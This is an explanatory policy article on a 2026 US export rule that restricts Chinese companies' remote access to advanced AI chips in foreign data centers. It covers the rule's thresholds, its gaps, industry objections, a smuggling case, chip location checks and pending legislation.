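The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted it, rather than BIS, according to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

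The rule still does not treat renting as an export. It controls the chips according to how the data center will use them. A supplier can work through it like this:

1. **The chip.** The rule covers chips under entry 3A090, except separate HBM, and computers that contain them, under entry 4A090. It also covers some related products, software and technology.
2. **The destination.** It applies to data centers in any foreign country. The supplier needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide significant computing power to certain companies. In export law, knowing includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions.
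3. **The customer.** Those companies are the ones with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. China, including Hong Kong, is one of more than twenty such countries.
4. **The amount.** "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. An H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 H200s stay under the limit and the 758th exceeds it.
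5. **Linked data centers.** An operator has to add up sites that it has networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. Otherwise it could put 700 chips in each of ten buildings.
6. **Later changes.** If a data center takes on a large Chinese customer after it has received the chips, its owner or operator needs a license at that point. Export law counts a change of use abroad as a transfer.
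7. **Review.** BIS considers applications case by case.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". A separate clause gives some shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media feed. This exemption matters a lot to a company like ByteDance, and it is hard to police. The same servers could rank videos during the evening peak and generate rollouts overnight. The operator would have to know what its customer was running as well as who the customer was.

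The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies with US headquarters do not need the license if their suppliers file regular reports, which Stan describes as monthly. An American cloud company can therefore keep building in Johor much more easily than a Malaysian one.

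Another part concerns chips that Chinese companies design themselves. A foundry such as TSMC must presume that a chip it makes on an advanced process is a restricted AI chip, unless the designer meets certain conditions. The rule removes some of the ways to overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent is headquartered. Officials had good reason to distrust designers' assurances, because Huawei had obtained millions of Ascend dies from TSMC through shell companies.

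### How much inference the limit allows

BIS says in the rule that it aims to keep Chinese companies from getting computing power they could use for the "training or running" of advanced models. That aim is broader than the one behind the 2023 thresholds, which BIS set with training in mind. But the limit is still set in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic performance.

A company limited to 757 H200s could not train a 2026 frontier model in any useful time. DeepSeek trained V3 in under two months, using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same arithmetic speed as H200s. Repeating that run with 757 H200s would take about five months.

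The limit constrains inference less. The chips would fill 94 servers. If 60 servers generated output at the speed the SGLang team measured on H100s and the other 34 processed prompts, they would produce about a million tokens a second. That is enough for about nine million users at 10,000 tokens each per day. It would not support ByteDance's chatbot, but most Chinese AI companies have fewer customers than that.

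A Chinese company could also rent 757 H200s from each of twenty unconnected cloud providers, for a total of about 15,000. These would be nearly useless for pre-training a large model, but they could serve users or generate rollouts. BIS might argue that the customer had linked the sites by dividing its work among them. The definition covers digital links, which supports that argument, but a provider that doesn't know about the other nineteen would lack the knowledge that triggers the requirement. A limit on each customer's total would work better, although somebody would have to collect the figures from every provider.

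### Chips that the rule leaves out

The H20 falls outside the new rule because the data-center and five-country requirements cover only chips in entry 3A090, and the H20's TPP and density are just below that entry's thresholds. The April 2025 letter applies only to H20 sales to China and to Chinese companies. A Malaysian cloud company could therefore buy H20s and rent ten thousand of them to Tencent without a license under either measure, unless BIS sends another letter.

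There may not be many H20s to rent. Nvidia sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside the China restrictions in mid-2025, or roughly 54,000 chips at $12,000 each, and nobody has reported where they ended up. The rental gap matters more for future products. A company could design a chip with the H20's balance of memory and computing power and sell it to data centers across Southeast Asia, which could then rent it to Chinese customers. RTX PRO 5500 cards can be sold and rented the same way.

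Adding the H20 to 3A090 would only partly help. Because the limit is measured in total processing performance (TPP), it would allow 5,067 H20s in place of 757 H200s, with more than five times the total memory bandwidth. BIS would also need to limit total bandwidth. A limit of 3,600 terabytes a second, which is what 757 H200s provide, would allow about 900 H20s.

Data centers inside the United States also seem to fall outside the rule, since it applies to chips that leave the country. A Chinese company renting from a data center in Virginia relies on the position BIS took in 2009. Wiley Rein's lawyers conclude that the new rule narrows that position considerably without abandoning it.

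### What cloud and chip companies object to

Law firms have set out most of the industry's early objections. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the 12,000,000 limit and on how it adds up linked sites. A cloud company that balances work across its whole network may have to count all its sites together or build separate systems for Chinese customers. One reply is that a looser limit would allow even more inference, which is the work companies can most easily spread over several sites.

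The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about earlier data centers "contestable". Companies built sites for Chinese customers while BIS's published opinions treated cloud access as outside the regulations, and the new rule casts doubt on whether some of those projects were lawful. This objection is strong if BIS punishes anyone for those projects, but weaker against the 90-day requirement, which applies to future service. BIS describes the requirement as a "logical extension" of a rule that already stopped the same Chinese companies from buying the chips.

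Suppliers must also trace the direct and indirect ownership of their customers. Banks do this routinely, but it is new to many companies that rent out chips, and a Chinese company can make it harder by going through a reseller or moving its headquarters. Cloud companies bill by the chip and the hour, so they have good records of how much each customer uses. This gives them an advantage over chip distributors, which may never see a chip again after selling it.

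BIS also gave the public no chance to comment before the rule took effect. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, though BIS cited its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Advance notice would have given Chinese companies time to sign long contracts, much as they stocked up on chips before earlier controls. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may still change the rule.

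Nvidia's older argument, that restrictions send customers to Huawei, applies to rentals too. It is less persuasive for now because Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China. But a Malaysian data center that loses its Chinese customers may eventually install Huawei's chips, and Chinese companies are the customers most likely to accept them.

Suppliers reacted more sharply than the rule required. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, describes a CNBC report that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialize in AI chips, if any of their capacity went to Chinese firms. The rule allows 12,000,000 TPP, or 757 H200s, and lets BIS approve more. The sellers probably judged that a small Chinese customer was not worth the risk of a violation. If the refusals last, they will limit Chinese rentals much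 more tightly than the rule does, and they will also restrict inference on chips that the rule doesn't cover. But the sellers tightened their terms quietly and can relax them the same way.

*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcoming the rule as an "important step". BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status in the US export control system. Singapore and Malaysia host too much of the chip trade to ignore this threat, but carrying it out would hurt American companies that depend on the same ports and factories.

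### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Limits on rentals make smuggled chips more valuable. Downing reported that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had reached $2.8 million even before the rule came out.

Smuggling may be very large in scale. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. The Johor campus holds 584,000 H100-equivalents on 473 megawatts, and at that ratio 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.9 million H100-equivalents. This conversion is rough because older chips do less work per watt, but even half that number would have more than four times the arithmetic capacity of the H20s on order in April 2025.

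The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. US officials suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, gives the government's account of its response. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents inspected the company's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. Singapore has also investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that passed through Singapore to Malaysia.

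More than two years after the investigation began, the departments were still promising to act against "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed to protect relations with China. If Trump is right, better technology for detecting diversion would not have been enough, because officials already had a suspect and chose not to act sooner.

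### Checking where a chip is

Several lawmakers want chips to include location verification to help with enforcement. In the usual design, a server at a known location sends a challenge to which only that chip can respond correctly, then times the response. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. A chip in Johor can respond to a server in Singapore in a millisecond or two, but the round trip to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, takes at least 26 milliseconds, whatever the chip's owner does. A fast response is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves little because network congestion can also cause delays.

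Location checks are accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, the distinction that matters most. They could not reliably tell Hong Kong from Shenzhen, about 30 kilometers away, which would matter for the H200s waiting in Hong Kong if Washington licensed chips for use only there. Someone could also disconnect a smuggled chip from the internet, though its failure to report would give investigators a lead. Nvidia reportedly developed optional location software in late 2025.

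Mandatory checks could reduce legal sales, since Beijing raised the H20's alleged security flaws soon after American lawmakers proposed such features. Opponents of the sales might not mind that result, but it would defeat the aim of those who want Chinese companies to keep using Nvidia's chips.

Location checks cannot detect rentals, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be. Only the owner's customer records show who is using it. The January 2026 rule relies on such records for licensed H200s, since it makes the Chinese recipient responsible for blocking unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). BIS has little means of checking how well recipients do this.

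### Bills in Congress

BIS can withdraw the remote-access rule as easily as it issued it, and courts have not yet considered whether its powers over exports extend to a data center's choice of customers. Congress could settle both matters. These were the main proposals in early December 2026:

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to remote access itself | Passed the House; pending in the Senate |
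| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licenses by law for advanced chips going to countries of concern | Approved by the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 |
| Review of licenses | Let Congress review licenses for advanced AI chips sold to China | Pending in the Senate |
| Chip tracking | Have the Commerce Department track AI chips to detect diversion | Pending in the Senate |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match US limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers | Pending in the Senate |

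The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would do the most to control Chinese access to inference. It would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate the computing services Chinese companies buy, whatever chips they run on and wherever those chips are, including in the United States. BIS would still have to decide how much service to allow, and total processing performance (TPP) would be a poor measure of that. Tokens would be a better measure, but a small model uses far less computing per token than a large one. BIS might do better to count chip-hours, weighted by the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth.

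Nanos and colleagues reported that Huang had returned to Nvidia by early December and that Congress had called him to a hearing. They expected more legislation, but any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. That date is six weeks before the 90-day period for existing data centers runs out.
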